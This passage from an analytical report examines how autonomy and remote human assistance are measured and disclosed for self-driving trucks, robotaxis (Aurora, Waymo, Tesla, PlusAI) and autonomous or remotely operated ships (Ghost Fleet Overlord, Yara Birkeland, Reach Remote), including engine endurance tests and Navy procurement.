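Aurora built its main performance measure around almost the same distinction. According to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the Autonomy Performance Indicator (API) counts on-site support against the truck because this will be the most expensive kind of support. On-site support means help from a local operator or from anyone else who is physically there. The API is the percentage of miles that fall into any of these groups:

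- miles that needed no on-site support;
- miles that the truck drove autonomously with remote input;
- miles on which the truck received support that Aurora later judged it had not needed, using internal analysis that includes simulation.

The total covers only "commercially-representative" miles on the route where Aurora planned to launch, between Dallas and Houston.

The invented voyage would score 96.2 percent on this measure, because only the 20 miles in harbour and the 24 during the repair count against it. This assumes that remote steering counts as remote input, a question that doesn't arise for Aurora's trucks. The API is higher than either of the system's shares because it leaves out the shore's contribution. Similarly, a truck could score 100 percent even if it needed advice on every mile.

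The indicator also covers problems unrelated to driving. A flat tyre counts against the truck even if the software drove perfectly, which makes sense if the aim is to test whether the truck can travel with nobody aboard. Because the API includes such problems, Aurora never expected it to reach 100 percent. A truck with a flat tyre can wait by the road until someone drives out to it, so a developer can tolerate more on-site support on a Texas highway than a shipowner can in mid-ocean.

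The rule that lets Aurora discount support it judges unnecessary is harder to assess. Without a rule like this, a cautious local operator who took over needlessly would lower the truck's score. But Aurora makes the judgment itself, and each event it discounts improves the result. Its simulations, like the one of the left turn in *VP-AutoTest*, also depend on predicting what other drivers would do.

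By the end of 2023 the API had reached 99 percent of miles, and Aurora turned to a stricter version, the percentage of loads with an API of 100 percent. Aurora's figures for loads and miles up to early 2025 imply an average trip of roughly 270 miles, so if 1 percent of miles need on-site support, that is an average of 2.7 miles per trip. Those miles could be spread evenly, so that every trip needs support, or concentrated in a few trips, so that nearly all the rest need none. Counting loads also better reflects whether trucks can run without a local operator, since a trip needs one if any stretch of it does.

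In late 2024, Aurora reported in *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* that over 80 percent of its loads needed no on-site support and that it expected about 90 percent at launch. The figure for the last quarter of 2024 was 79 percent because of a software problem in the first two weeks. Without those weeks it was 88 percent. If Aurora hauled about the same number of loads each week, only about 30 percent of loads in the first two weeks needed no on-site support, a drop that the quarterly average largely hides.

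Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) gives the last values. In that quarter 88 percent of all loads had an API of 100 percent, as did 95 percent of loads on the software release that Aurora intended to launch. The other 5 percent of loads on that release needed help on site. Aurora compared the 95 percent with its estimate of 90 percent. That's reasonable, since the other releases weren't going to drive without a local operator, but the letter doesn't give the number of loads behind the 95 percent. Aurora began regular driverless operations on 27 April 2025. Besides the API, it had required a completed safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the trucks were acceptably safe.

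While preparing for the launch, Aurora cut the local operators in each truck from two to one, partly to force itself to make full use of remote assistance. This halves the operator-hours aboard but doesn't directly affect the API, which depends on whether the truck needed on-site help, not on how many people could give it.

After the launch, Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) and the two quarterly letters that followed no longer gave an API value. Aurora instead emphasised driverless miles, which passed 250,000 in January 2026 according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). That total doesn't show how often staff had to go out to a truck. Some of these trucks also had a person aboard. According to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), Aurora planned to start driverless operations "without a partner-requested observer" in the second quarter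 of 2026, on new trucks with a new hardware kit. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes that kit as still undergoing validation. Neither takeover counts nor the API reflect the presence of an observer who never touches anything.

### Is remote advice a form of driving?

When Aurora counts a mile with remote input as autonomous, it assumes that a person who gives advice isn't driving. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, takes the same position. It says its remote operators respond to specific requests from the cars and don't continuously monitor the cars, and that the car's software can use or reject their advice.

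Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, disagrees. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* responds to Waymo's testimony at a US Senate hearing in February 2026. He accepts that Waymo's staff don't have a remote steering wheel, but argues that a person can do part of the driving without one. Someone who answers a car's query about the colour of a traffic light is doing something a driver has to do. Waymo had called such an answer "just one additional input". Koopman replied that the accelerator pedal has also been just one input among many for decades, since a computer decides how much torque reaches the wheels.

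Koopman suggests a car may drop from Level 4 to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it waits for help. The engineering body SAE defines these levels in its J3016 standard. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its operating limits and needs no human to rescue it. At Level 2, it steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises and remains responsible for noticing hazards. He says the standard permits such changes mid-journey.

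Waymo's best argument is that the software can reject a remote operator's advice. This protects the car from some bad advice but not all of it. In Motional's example, the car detects an object in the path the operator suggested and doesn't proceed. But a car requests help with a traffic light because it can't read the light reliably. It can still check for cross traffic, but it has little to compare the operator's answer with, so Koopman is right that in practice the human decides what colour the light is.

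Koopman's Level 2 label is less convincing. A Level 2 driver watches the road continuously and is supposed to catch mistakes that the system doesn't notice. A remote operator who answers one question does neither, so the label would imply supervision that the car doesn't have. Koopman proposes it cautiously, writing that a case "could (perhaps should)" be made for it.

IMO's vocabulary applies to ships, but it fits better because with it, different control actions can be attributed to different agents. When a person reads a traffic light for a car, that person performs one control action remotely and the software performs the others. Nobody has to decide whether the whole car was autonomous at that moment, which is consistent with Rødseth and Wennersberg's view that autonomy has no levels.

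How one classifies remote advice still affects the count. Suppose a robotaxi stops once during a 30-minute trip and gets 30 seconds of remote help. If advice is not driving, the car was autonomous for all of the time and all of the distance. If the car was at Level 2 while it waited, its autonomous share of time falls to 98.3 percent and the log gains a change of mode. Its autonomous share of distance is still 100 percent, because the car didn't move during those 30 seconds. Motional says that its cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly when they get remote help, so a share of distance can miss almost all of that help under either classification.

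Counting trips shows how often trucks get remote help. PlusAI (2025), another developer of self-driving trucks, reported that 98 percent of its miles were autonomous in the first half of 2025, up from 97 percent in the previous half-year, but only 76 percent of its trips were free of remote assistance, up from 69 percent. Almost one trip in four involved remote help, which would not have counted against PlusAI under Aurora's definition. Aurora's percentage of loads can't be compared with PlusAI's percentage of trips, despite looking similar, because Aurora's covers help on site and PlusAI's covers remote help.

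Few companies disclose rates like PlusAI's. May Mobility, which kept its own rate confidential, told Markey that such numbers aren't comparable because nobody has standardised them. Motional gave a breakdown instead of a rate. Help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now. Motional attributes the change to better lane changing and avoidance, which may well be right. But the share can fall either because the cars request help with obstacles less often or because they request help with other things more often. Without the number of interactions per mile or per trip, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

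If the ship on the invented voyage stops being fully autonomous only during the ten minutes when the remote operator gives advice, the system's share of time falls from 93 to 92.8 percent. If all 3 hours on the suggested route count as human-directed, it falls to 90 percent. Either way, 6 hours still need someone aboard, so how the advice is classified doesn't affect whether the crew can leave. It may affect which qualifications and licences the people ashore need, and who is accountable when their advice is wrong.

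## What have crewed trials at sea shown?

Between 2019 and 2021, the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office and the US Navy sent two converted supply ships on long runs under software control, in a programme called Ghost Fleet Overlord. *Ranger*'s voyage from Alabama to California was one of these runs, and the others produced similar figures.

### The Ghost Fleet runs

In the first phase, which ended in September 2019, engineers installed autonomy software on both ships, made their machinery more reliable and tested the software for more than 600 hours. Army Recognition's *US Navy USV program Ghost Fleet Overlord test vessels* (2020) describes the final demonstration, held before the long runs, in which both ships took part in encounters that followed the international rules for preventing collisions at sea.

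| Run | Distance (nautical miles) | Autonomous share | Aboard | Ashore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two four-day transits, announced June 2020 | Over 3,200 | Over 181 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Ranger*, Gulf Coast to California, autumn 2020 | Over 4,700 | About 97% of the time | A crew | Navy sailors commanding the mission |
| *Ranger*, exercise Dawn Blitz, December 2020 | About 950 | About 98% of the time under way (over 130 hours) | Not stated | Not stated |
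| *Nomad*, Gulf Coast to West Coast, 2021 | 4,421 | 98% of the distance | Not stated | Navy sailors commanding the mission |

The figures for the first pair of transits come from a Navy tweet that Army Recognition repeats. Lopez reported both of *Ranger*'s runs, and the U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021) covers *Nomad*'s. The sailors ashore came from Surface Development Squadron One, a unit that experiments with uncrewed ships. On *Nomad*'s voyage they worked from an operations centre the Navy had set up for the purpose.

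The tweet gave hours but no percentage. If the first two runs lasted exactly four days each, or 192 hours in total, the software was in control for roughly 94 percent of that time.

Lopez doesn't say whether *Ranger*'s 97 percent covers all 48 days of the passage or only the time under way. If it covers all 48 days, the remaining 3 percent is about 35 hours. If it covers only the time under way, the remainder is about 8 hours, because the 4,700 nautical miles would take about 11 days at the nearly 18 knots the test ship averaged on earlier transits. The crew spent some of those hours taking the ship through the Panama Canal, which Lopez calls one of the few occasions when they guided it.

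During the Dawn Blitz exercise, *Ranger* averaged only about 7 knots because it had to loiter and hold its position as well as travel. It was the first Overlord ship to work with Navy ships. People were in control for less than three hours of the exercise. That is a better result than the same percentage on an ocean crossing, because *Ranger* had more to do and more ships were nearby, although their crews presumably knew that the test ship was coming.

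*Nomad*'s figure is a share of distance, so the remaining 2 percent of its 4,421 nautical miles is about 88 nautical miles. *Nomad* went through the canal, which is about 43 nautical miles long, in manual mode, so the canal probably accounts for about half of the distance that people steered. The Navy calls *Nomad* an "unmanned vessel" and doesn't mention a crew, but it's hard to see how the ship could have passed through the locks in manual mode with nobody aboard.

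None of these accounts includes the number of takeovers or of ships that the software had to avoid. The number of ships is needed to judge how well the software avoids collisions, because a voyage of 4,421 nautical miles might involve hundreds of close encounters or only a handful.

### Thirty days without an engineer

*Ranger* had a crew who could keep the engines, pumps and generators running, and the 97 percent doesn't cover any of that work.

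The 15-metre research trimaran *Mayflower* set out across the Atlantic on 15 June 2021, eight days after the Navy announced *Nomad*'s voyage, with nobody aboard to make repairs. Its operators abandoned the trip because of mechanical problems, according to *Developments with Autonomous Ships* (2022), a list compiled for ship traffic managers by IALA, an international body for navigation aids.

The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) reports that the US Congress was concerned about the maturity of the autonomy and the reliability of propulsion machinery on ocean crossings. In the defence law for 2021, Congress told the Navy to run the machinery for 720 continuous hours (30 days) before it began developing large uncrewed ships.

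According to Seapower's *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone*, each test began with 100 hours of preliminary running. For the next 720 hours, nobody could intervene, repair anything or carry out routine maintenance. A Caterpillar diesel generator in Virginia was the first to pass. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys ships, calls the test a "no touch" demonstration in *U.S. Navy Successfully Completes Large Unmanned Surface Vessel Testing Milestone* (2023).

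Five more systems had passed by September 2024, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024). Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU each supplied the engines for two of the six. NAVSEA mentions no failures, but the last test took 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September, and the procedure needs only about 34. The engineers may have spent the extra time setting up, or they may have had to restart the test.

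Thirty days is a demanding target, because a ship moving at the speed of the first Overlord transits would cover nearly 13,000 nautical miles in that time, more than twice the distance from Alabama to California. NAVSEA concludes that propulsion systems are mature enough to power an uncrewed ship for 30 days without maintenance, but the evidence doesn't fully support that. The first and last tests took place on land, the last at a truck company's site in Utah, so neither exposed the engines to swell or salt water. Each system also passed only once, which isn't enough to establish a low failure rate.

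In December 2025, Congress repealed the 2021 requirement and instead required every future contract for a medium or large uncrewed ship to include the 720-hour run. A builder can do the test on land or at sea, but the equipment has to match what the ship will carry, and nobody may repair or maintain the propulsion or electrical systems during the run. The Navy can't accept delivery until the test succeeds, and until then it must hold back at least 20 percent of the payment, or 10 percent from a small business. The new test is closer to a test of what the Navy is buying, because the old rule called for testing a type of engine before the Navy had designed a ship around it.

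### What the Navy bought

Meanwhile, the programme that the Overlord ships were meant to inform changed twice. In 2025 the Navy merged its plans for large and medium uncrewed ships into one programme, the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC). Congress then prohibited construction contracts for the first MASC ships until the Navy certified that they were purpose-built to operate without the support systems a crew needs. *Ranger*, which can sail with or without a crew, would not have met that requirement.

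A ship with no bunks, galley or bridge is cheaper and simpler, but it is harder to test because a crew can't easily live aboard for a 48-day trial. The developer has to gain that experience on another ship or put the people somewhere else.

The Navy soon cancelled MASC as well and replaced it with a competition in which companies bring existing designs for medium uncrewed ships and test them at sea, according to ExecutiveBiz's *5 Navy MUSV Updates GovCons Can't Afford to Miss* (2026). The competition opened in March 2026 (Collins, *All About the Navy's MUSV*, 2026). At the end of May, the Navy chose seven companies for the sea tests, according to *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (Barrett, 2026).

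Four months later the Navy announced an order for 30 ships, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic Technologies. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, calls this an important step in an area where the Navy has persistently struggled. The ships cost an average of $40 million each, and the first should arrive before the end of fiscal 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*.

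The sea tests covered perceiving surrounding traffic, navigating by the collision regulations, and completing a long mission. ExecutiveGov reports that the companies completed the tests but does not give the hours, distances or number of takeovers. The public therefore knows less about the trials behind a $1.2 billion order than about *Ranger*'s voyage six years earlier. As worded, the new 720-hour rule covers these 30 ships, so their machinery must still pass a month-long test before the Navy can accept them.

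### Civil trials

Civil developers have also usually put a crew aboard and a team ashore, but mostly over shorter distances and with fewer published numbers.

| Trial | Distance | Autonomous share | Aboard | Remote role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Suzaku*, Japan (as planned for February 2022) | Tokyo Bay to Nagoya | Not stated | A crew | A support and control centre in Chiba |
| *SeaZip 3*, Netherlands | 11 staged encounters | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
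| *Eidsvaag Pioner*, Norway | About 160 nautical miles | Not stated | A crew | A centre in Ålesund that managed the voyage and occasionally took control |

*Suzaku* is a 749-gross-ton container ship that carries domestic cargo. The Chiba centre opened in September 2021, five months before the planned voyage. The route began and ended in bays where the authorities monitor and organise traffic, so the ship would meet the heaviest traffic at the start and end of the voyage. IALA compiled its list in January 2022, a month before the voyage, so the entry for the voyage describes only the plan.

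The same list includes the *Nellie Bly*, a 10-metre tug that the American company Sea Machines took around Denmark, but gives only the tug's size. Sea Machines was later among the companies that completed the US Navy's 2026 tests, but it did not win any of the three production orders.

The Dutch trial staged encounters between vessels rather than accumulating miles. *SeaZip 3*, a 26-metre boat that normally carries crews to offshore sites, met a training ship and a coastguard towing vessel in 11 scenarios about five nautical miles off Den Helder. The team ran each scenario in a simulator first, then repeated it at sea with the autonomous system making the evasive manoeuvres through the boat's autopilot, according to Baird Maritime's *Joint Industry Project Autonomous Shipping conducts first sea trials*.

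Engineers probably learn more about collision avoidance from an hour of these scenarios than from a day in open ocean, because every scenario requires a decision. Running the same scenario twice also lets them check how far they can trust the simulator. However, the two other ships were part of the experiment, so their crews would not act unexpectedly, as a fishing boat's crew might.

The trial showed how the system reached its decisions, and that such systems needed further testing before they could handle complex traffic more efficiently. Of the trials described here, this one has the clearest reported limit on what its software could do. The organisers had designed the scenarios to find such limits, while a percentage for a whole voyage can hide them, so the result doesn't mean the software was worse than *Ranger*'s.

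Splash247's *Autonomous trial runs progress in Norway* describes a trial in which the fish-feed carrier *Eidsvaag Pioner* attempted a complete working trip. In 13 hours, the ship undocked automatically, left harbour, passed between islands, avoided other traffic, reached an offshore fish farm, manoeuvred there and returned to dock automatically. A captain and an engineer ashore monitored everything and sometimes controlled the ship remotely. The crew were aboard for safety and to meet regulations.

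That voyage was about 3 percent as long as *Ranger*'s, but it included docking and narrow water, where ships normally depend most on people. Splash247 doesn't report how much of the 13 hours was handled by the software and how much by people ashore. That split would have been the most useful number from the trial, because a ship that docks itself needs very different staffing from one that a captain docks from Ålesund.

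Other developers extended their trials in steps. The Belgian company Seafar steered the inland container vessel *Deseo* remotely from Antwerp, first between Zeebrugge and Vlissingen and then all the way to Antwerp. Another inland vessel, *Factofour*, had equipment for autonomous sailing but at first only gathered data. In Norway, the passenger ferry *Bastø Fosen VI* has used automatic docking on a regular service since February 2020, with its crew still aboard. Like the airliners that landed themselves on clear days, it can build up experience while in commercial service.

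### Yara Birkeland

In 2017, the fertiliser company Yara and the technology company Kongsberg announced an electric container ship that would carry Yara's products along the Norwegian coast, initially with a crew. Kongsberg first planned to start in the second half of 2018. When it later published *Final design of Yara Birkeland revealed*, it expected the first tests in early 2019 and fully autonomous operation in 2020.

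The date had already slipped to 2022 when the companies paused the project during the coronavirus pandemic, according to Maritime Business World's *Yara Birkeland project paused due to coronavirus*. When the ship was ready, the companies announced a two-year test period that would end with certification, according to Kongsberg's *First fully emission free container ship*. Yara later moved the expected end of the trial from late 2024 to early 2026, according to an account from around the second anniversary of the ship's christening.

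*Yara Birkeland* was working throughout this period. It began commercial service in spring 2022 and had made 175 voyages by the time of that account, carrying 21,826 containers between Herøya and Brevik, which are 11 nautical miles apart. That averages 125 containers per voyage, slightly more than the ship can carry at once, so each voyage was probably a round trip. In that case the ship had covered about 3,900 nautical miles, less than *Nomad* covered in one passage, but had left and approached a quay about 350 times.

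In March 2023 the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage under human supervision. Soon it could leave the quay, cross to Brevik and dock by itself while a navigator watched. Three people remained aboard, for what Yara calls regulatory reasons. People were also still needed to moor the ship by hand while engineers tested robotic arms for the job. Tests had not yet begun on the system meant to interpret the ship's surroundings and decide how to respond to other vessels, obstacles and weather. Until that system worked, the ship relied partly on the navigator to avoid collisions.

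Yara's project manager said the ship was delayed because robust technical solutions took longer than expected and there were no regulations for such a ship. Each problem made the other worse, because the companies had to develop a solution and show that it was reliable before they could find out whether the authorities would accept it. The pandemic caused some of the delay, but the timetable had already slipped by two years before it began.

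The companies have since begun moving the crew's jobs ashore one at a time. Yara planned to transfer the ship's electrician to the remote operations centre in Horten, reducing the crew to two. The chief engineer was next, and Kongsberg built a workstation from which one chief engineer can monitor and control power, ballast and deck machinery on *Yara Birkeland* and on *Marit* and *Therese*, two electric barges owned by the grocery company ASKO.

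Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that three ships were operating without a chief engineer aboard by mid-2026. She doesn't name them, but they are almost certainly these three. The next step is to get approval to move the navigator ashore, then the captain. *Marit* still carried two people. *Yara Birkeland* was therefore very probably still sailing with a crew six years after it was supposed to run without one.

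The engineer was the first to leave the ship's crew, and the navigator and captain will be the last, even though the ship could steer and dock itself in 2023. The engineer went first because, as Kongsberg's Pål André Eriksen explains, much of that job already consisted of monitoring automated systems. Doing without an engineer aboard is also easier because the ship is electric and its route takes only an hour, so an engineer can meet it at the quay if something breaks. For the US Navy, the engines were a harder problem than the steering, because its software could steer across an ocean but its diesel engines had to run for a month with nobody aboard to fix them.

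Moving people ashore saves little if each ship still needs its own crew on land. In late May 2026, the European research project SEAMLESS demonstrated in the Oslofjord how one team might manage several ships. The operators normally see only the most important information about each ship. If one has a problem, an alarm sounds and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several have problems at once, another remote crew takes responsibility for some of the work. This arrangement can handle two ships that need steering at the same moment, but only if the second crew is free and can understand the situation in time. The company therefore has to count the standby crew when it works out how many ships each operator can handle.

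### Reach Remote

The Norwegian company Reach Subsea got approval sooner to sail a vessel without a crew. Its 24-metre *Reach Remote 1* maps and inspects the seabed. The Norwegian authorities at first required it to work with a support vessel but later lifted that requirement, according to Offshore Engineer's *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations*.

A company can test a ship that has no room for people by sending a crewed support vessel with it. The support crew can see traffic, smoke or a drifting ship, and can come to help. But they can't feel an unusual vibration or put out a small fire before it spreads, so the trial is closer to real uncrewed operation than one with a crew aboard. It is also expensive, because the company has to pay for the support vessel and its crew.

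In October 2025, the Norwegian Maritime Authority gave *Reach Remote 1* a permit to operate without that support vessel. Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025) notes that the vessel was already in full commercial operation and the permit began the last phase before full certification. The authority later issued a certificate that completed Norwegian approval for commercial work in European waters, according to Baird Maritime's *Reach Subsea secures pipeline inspection contract with Equinor*. The Equinor contract covers about 3,500 km of pipeline, with most of the offshore work due in the second quarter of 2026.

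Other countries followed. Offshore Energy's *Reach Subsea cleared to operate in Australian waters* reports that Australia certified a sister vessel, *Reach Remote 2*, together with its remote operations centre. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency judged the safety measures for *Reach Remote 1* to be at least equivalent to what international rules require, according to AGCC's *Reach Subsea receives letter of approval for UK operations*. In the agency's *UK Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026), Reach Remote's vice president, Bjørg Mathisen Døving, credits the British and Norwegian authorities with quickly agreeing on a practical route to approval.

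*Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that Reach had to prove its control was as good as on a crewed vessel, or better. That is different from proving that the vessel could do without human control. *Reach Remote 1* was approved as a remotely operated vessel, with qualified people watching it closely from land. The *Yara Birkeland* project aims to have software do much more of the work, on hour-long cargo trips through a fjord with a quay at each end. Both vessels had the same regulator, so the lack of rules for uncrewed ships can't fully explain why *Yara Birkeland* took so much longer.

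Krogness says *Reach Remote 1* needs 75 percent fewer crew and produces 90 percent lower emissions than the larger offshore ships it can replace. If the first figure is right, about a quarter of the jobs moved ashore and the rest disappeared, partly because a small vessel with no one living aboard needs less looking after. She explains that cargo lines can't simply copy this because a freighter has to remain large enough for its freight, so replacing its crew with an equal number of people on land would save much less. The owners need one shore crew to handle several ships, which requires more autonomy than *Reach Remote 1* has.

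In Kongsberg's *Remote control*, Døving says that Reach Subsea had most to learn about organising itself around an uncrewed vessel hundreds of kilometres offshore, including logistics and coordinating teams in several places. The company built its own digital platform, Reach Horizon, to manage this, and it streams live video from the vessel's operations.

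## How did road vehicles move the human from the driver's seat to a remote centre?

A ship's owner can move the crew ashore one job at a time, as Yara is doing with its engineer, navigator and captain. A taxi has only a driver, so its crew can't be moved in stages. Developers of robotaxis and trucks have instead made the change gradual by removing the driver in one city, on one kind of road or for one group of passengers at a time.

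Waymo has gone furthest in removing the driver. It launched rides in Phoenix in 2020 with nobody at the wheel and has since expanded to 14 cities, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*.

### Waymo's steps

In the summer of 2026, Waymo had cars at every stage at once. The examples below come from Waymo's announcements in July and August. Waymo calls its safety drivers "specialists".

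| At the wheel | Passengers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist | Not stated | The Hyundai IONIQ 5, its newest model |
| Nobody | Waymo employees | Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa (about to begin in July) |
| Nobody | People from a waiting list | Houston and Dallas, from February |
| Nobody | Anyone with the app | Houston and Dallas, from August |

The local operator leaves after the first of these steps. From then on, a car can get the same remote help no matter who is in the back seat, so the later steps mostly add exposure. They also extend the risk from Waymo's employees to the public.

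Waymo says that driving with a specialist present lets it validate the technology for operation without one. Before a deployment on public roads, the system goes through a formal safety review against acceptance criteria that the company has published. The summer's announcements don't give a threshold for removing the specialist, such as how far the Hyundai must drive between takeovers. Before Waymo opens a new kind of road to the public, its final tests are run with the driver's seat empty, as it planned to do on the freeways around Dallas.

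The review draws on a safety case, as Aurora's launch did. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited how Waymo writes the claims in its safety case, finds evidence for them and manages the process. According to Waymo, the auditors read its policies, interviewed staff, and found that the programme met industry guidance and an international standard for safety cases. They also spent several days observing remote assistance. These audits are good evidence that Waymo has a sound procedure for deciding when a car is ready, but they can't show that the evidence for any particular city was strong enough.

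### How much help can 70 people give?

When a Waymo car has nobody at the wheel, any human help with driving comes from the company's remote operators. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that he asked seven companies how often such staff intervene and all seven refused to say. But Waymo did disclose how many it has on duty, which sets an upper limit on how often they can intervene.

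In February 2026 the 3,000 cars that shared about 70 remote operators drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo. The company didn't give the hours the cars spent driving, so the calculation needs an assumed average speed, here 20 mph including stops:

70 × 24 × 7 = 11,760 operator-hours a week

4,000,000 miles ÷ 20 mph = 200,000 vehicle-hours a week

11,760 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 5.9%

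If each operator helped one car at a time, the cars received help for at most about 6 percent of their driving time.

This is a ceiling because it assumes that every operator spends their whole shift helping cars. Operators wait between requests, and if they were all busy all the time, cars would have to queue for help. Some of the 70 also belong to a team that coordinates with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions. If the operators spent a quarter of their time helping cars, the share would be about 1.5 percent. Waymo hasn't disclosed how busy they are, so the true share could be anywhere below the ceiling.

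The assumed speed is the least certain number in the calculation. The ceiling is 4.4 percent at 15 mph and 8.8 percent at 30 mph. Help per ride doesn't depend on speed, and 11,760 hours over 400,000 rides is at most 1 minute 46 seconds each. That would be enough for three half-minute answers on every ride, so the ceiling doesn't prove that help is rare.

Waymo's own figures, if accurate, rule out the suspicion that people are secretly driving its fleet from a distance. Driving remotely for 200,000 hours a week would require about 1,190 people on duty day and night, 17 times as many as the company reported.

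The fleet has since grown to over 3,800 cars, according to Jalopnik in September 2026. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Jalopnik still used the February count of 70 remote operators. If that number were still right, the ceiling would have fallen to about 1 minute 25 seconds of operator time per ride, but Waymo may well have hired more people.

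The 70 people Jalopnik says the fleet relies on are only those on duty at any one time. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 294 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. About half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas, according to Markey's office. Each Waymo depot also has about 70 workers who park, charge, repair and clean the cars, so four or five depots would employ about as many people as the whole remote assistance operation. The 6 percent figure doesn't include any of the depot workers' hours.

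Remote help can be important even when it takes up a small share of the time. Markey's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The car's software could in principle have rejected the operator's answer, but it didn't. The mistake would add very little to a record of assisted time.

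### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla gives its remote operators more control than Waymo does. It told Markey that they can take control of a robotaxi and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool that lets a trained employee move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph with the steering held at a fixed angle. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, a summary of reporting by the news site Electrek.

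Tesla has also removed its local operators in some places before others. Its Austin cars had safety monitors aboard in 2025, but by August 2026 the fleet appeared to be running without them, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. In California, every Tesla robotaxi still had a safety driver at the wheel that October, as Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports.

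Tesla's evidence for going further is mostly mileage. In July 2026 it claimed more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Six weeks later, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that the total had passed one million. That is roughly 100,000 new miles a week, compared with Waymo's four million.

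"Notable" is Tesla's own word, and 380,000 miles is a short distance for judging crashes. Human drivers would have had one or two injury crashes over that distance, at the rate Waymo uses for them in its own cities. Tesla's limited service hours have also kept some conditions out of the record. In early October it moved the end of service in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., and Elon Musk explained that the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

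Remote driving has produced crashes of its own. Tesla has filed 36 reports of robotaxi incidents with the US road safety regulator, and in five of them a remote operator had taken control before the collision:

| When and where | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barrier | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump | Not stated |
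| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | About 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster | About 1 mph |

The first of these crashes began when the human monitor in the car couldn't get it to move. A remote operator took over, accelerated and turned left into a fence, so having a local operator aboard didn't prevent the crash.

About one in seven of the crashes (five of 36) happened under remote driving. Remote operators almost certainly drive far less than a seventh of the miles, so the cars probably crash more often per mile under remote driving than under the software. This comparison is unfair to the operators, though, because they are likely to take over when a car is already stuck somewhere awkward, like the Dallas car that had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. To judge how well remote driving works, an outsider would need to know how many such rescues succeeded, but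 Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators intervene.

### Aurora's observer

Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat after starting driverless service. When it launched between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, an observer rode in the back on some trips. On 16 May, after more than 6,000 driverless miles, its chief executive announced in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (Urmson, 2025) that the observer would move to the front. PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked for someone in the driver's seat because the trucks had prototype parts.

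Urmson wrote that safe operation didn't require this, citing the safety case, with its nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests. The company that wrote the software therefore considered the truck ready, while PACCAR, which built the chassis, considered it not quite ready. Both judgements could be reasonable, since PACCAR was concerned about its own parts.

Accounts differ on what the observer could do. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reports that the observer could intervene if needed. Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck, which would pull over by itself if necessary. Lockridge's *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (2026) quotes an Aurora spokesperson as saying that observers "could be in any seat".

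These accounts are compatible if the observer could take over but was told not to. But if the seat made no difference, it is unclear what PACCAR gained by asking for the move. Michigan Public's *Will technology provide a boost to truck drivers* (2025) reports that when a reporter rode in one of the trucks in late 2025, the observer in the front seat was A.J. Jenkins, a longtime truck driver. Someone with that experience could probably take the wheel in an emergency, whatever the job description said.

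By the end of June 2026, Aurora's trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* describes the observer as a safeguard that had ridden along on the existing fleet since its debut, so a person was probably within reach of the wheel for most of those miles. Aurora's and Waymo's driverless totals therefore measure different things, because Waymo's cars had nobody in that position.

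In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of trucks with nobody in the front seats, though a member of its roadside assistance team may ride in the rear on some trips to help with breakdowns and gather feedback. The truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had not fully approved operation without an observer, so Aurora switched to trucks built by International so it could leave the driver's seat empty. Its disagreement with PACCAR was still unresolved. By October Aurora had passed 500,000 driverless miles, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads*.

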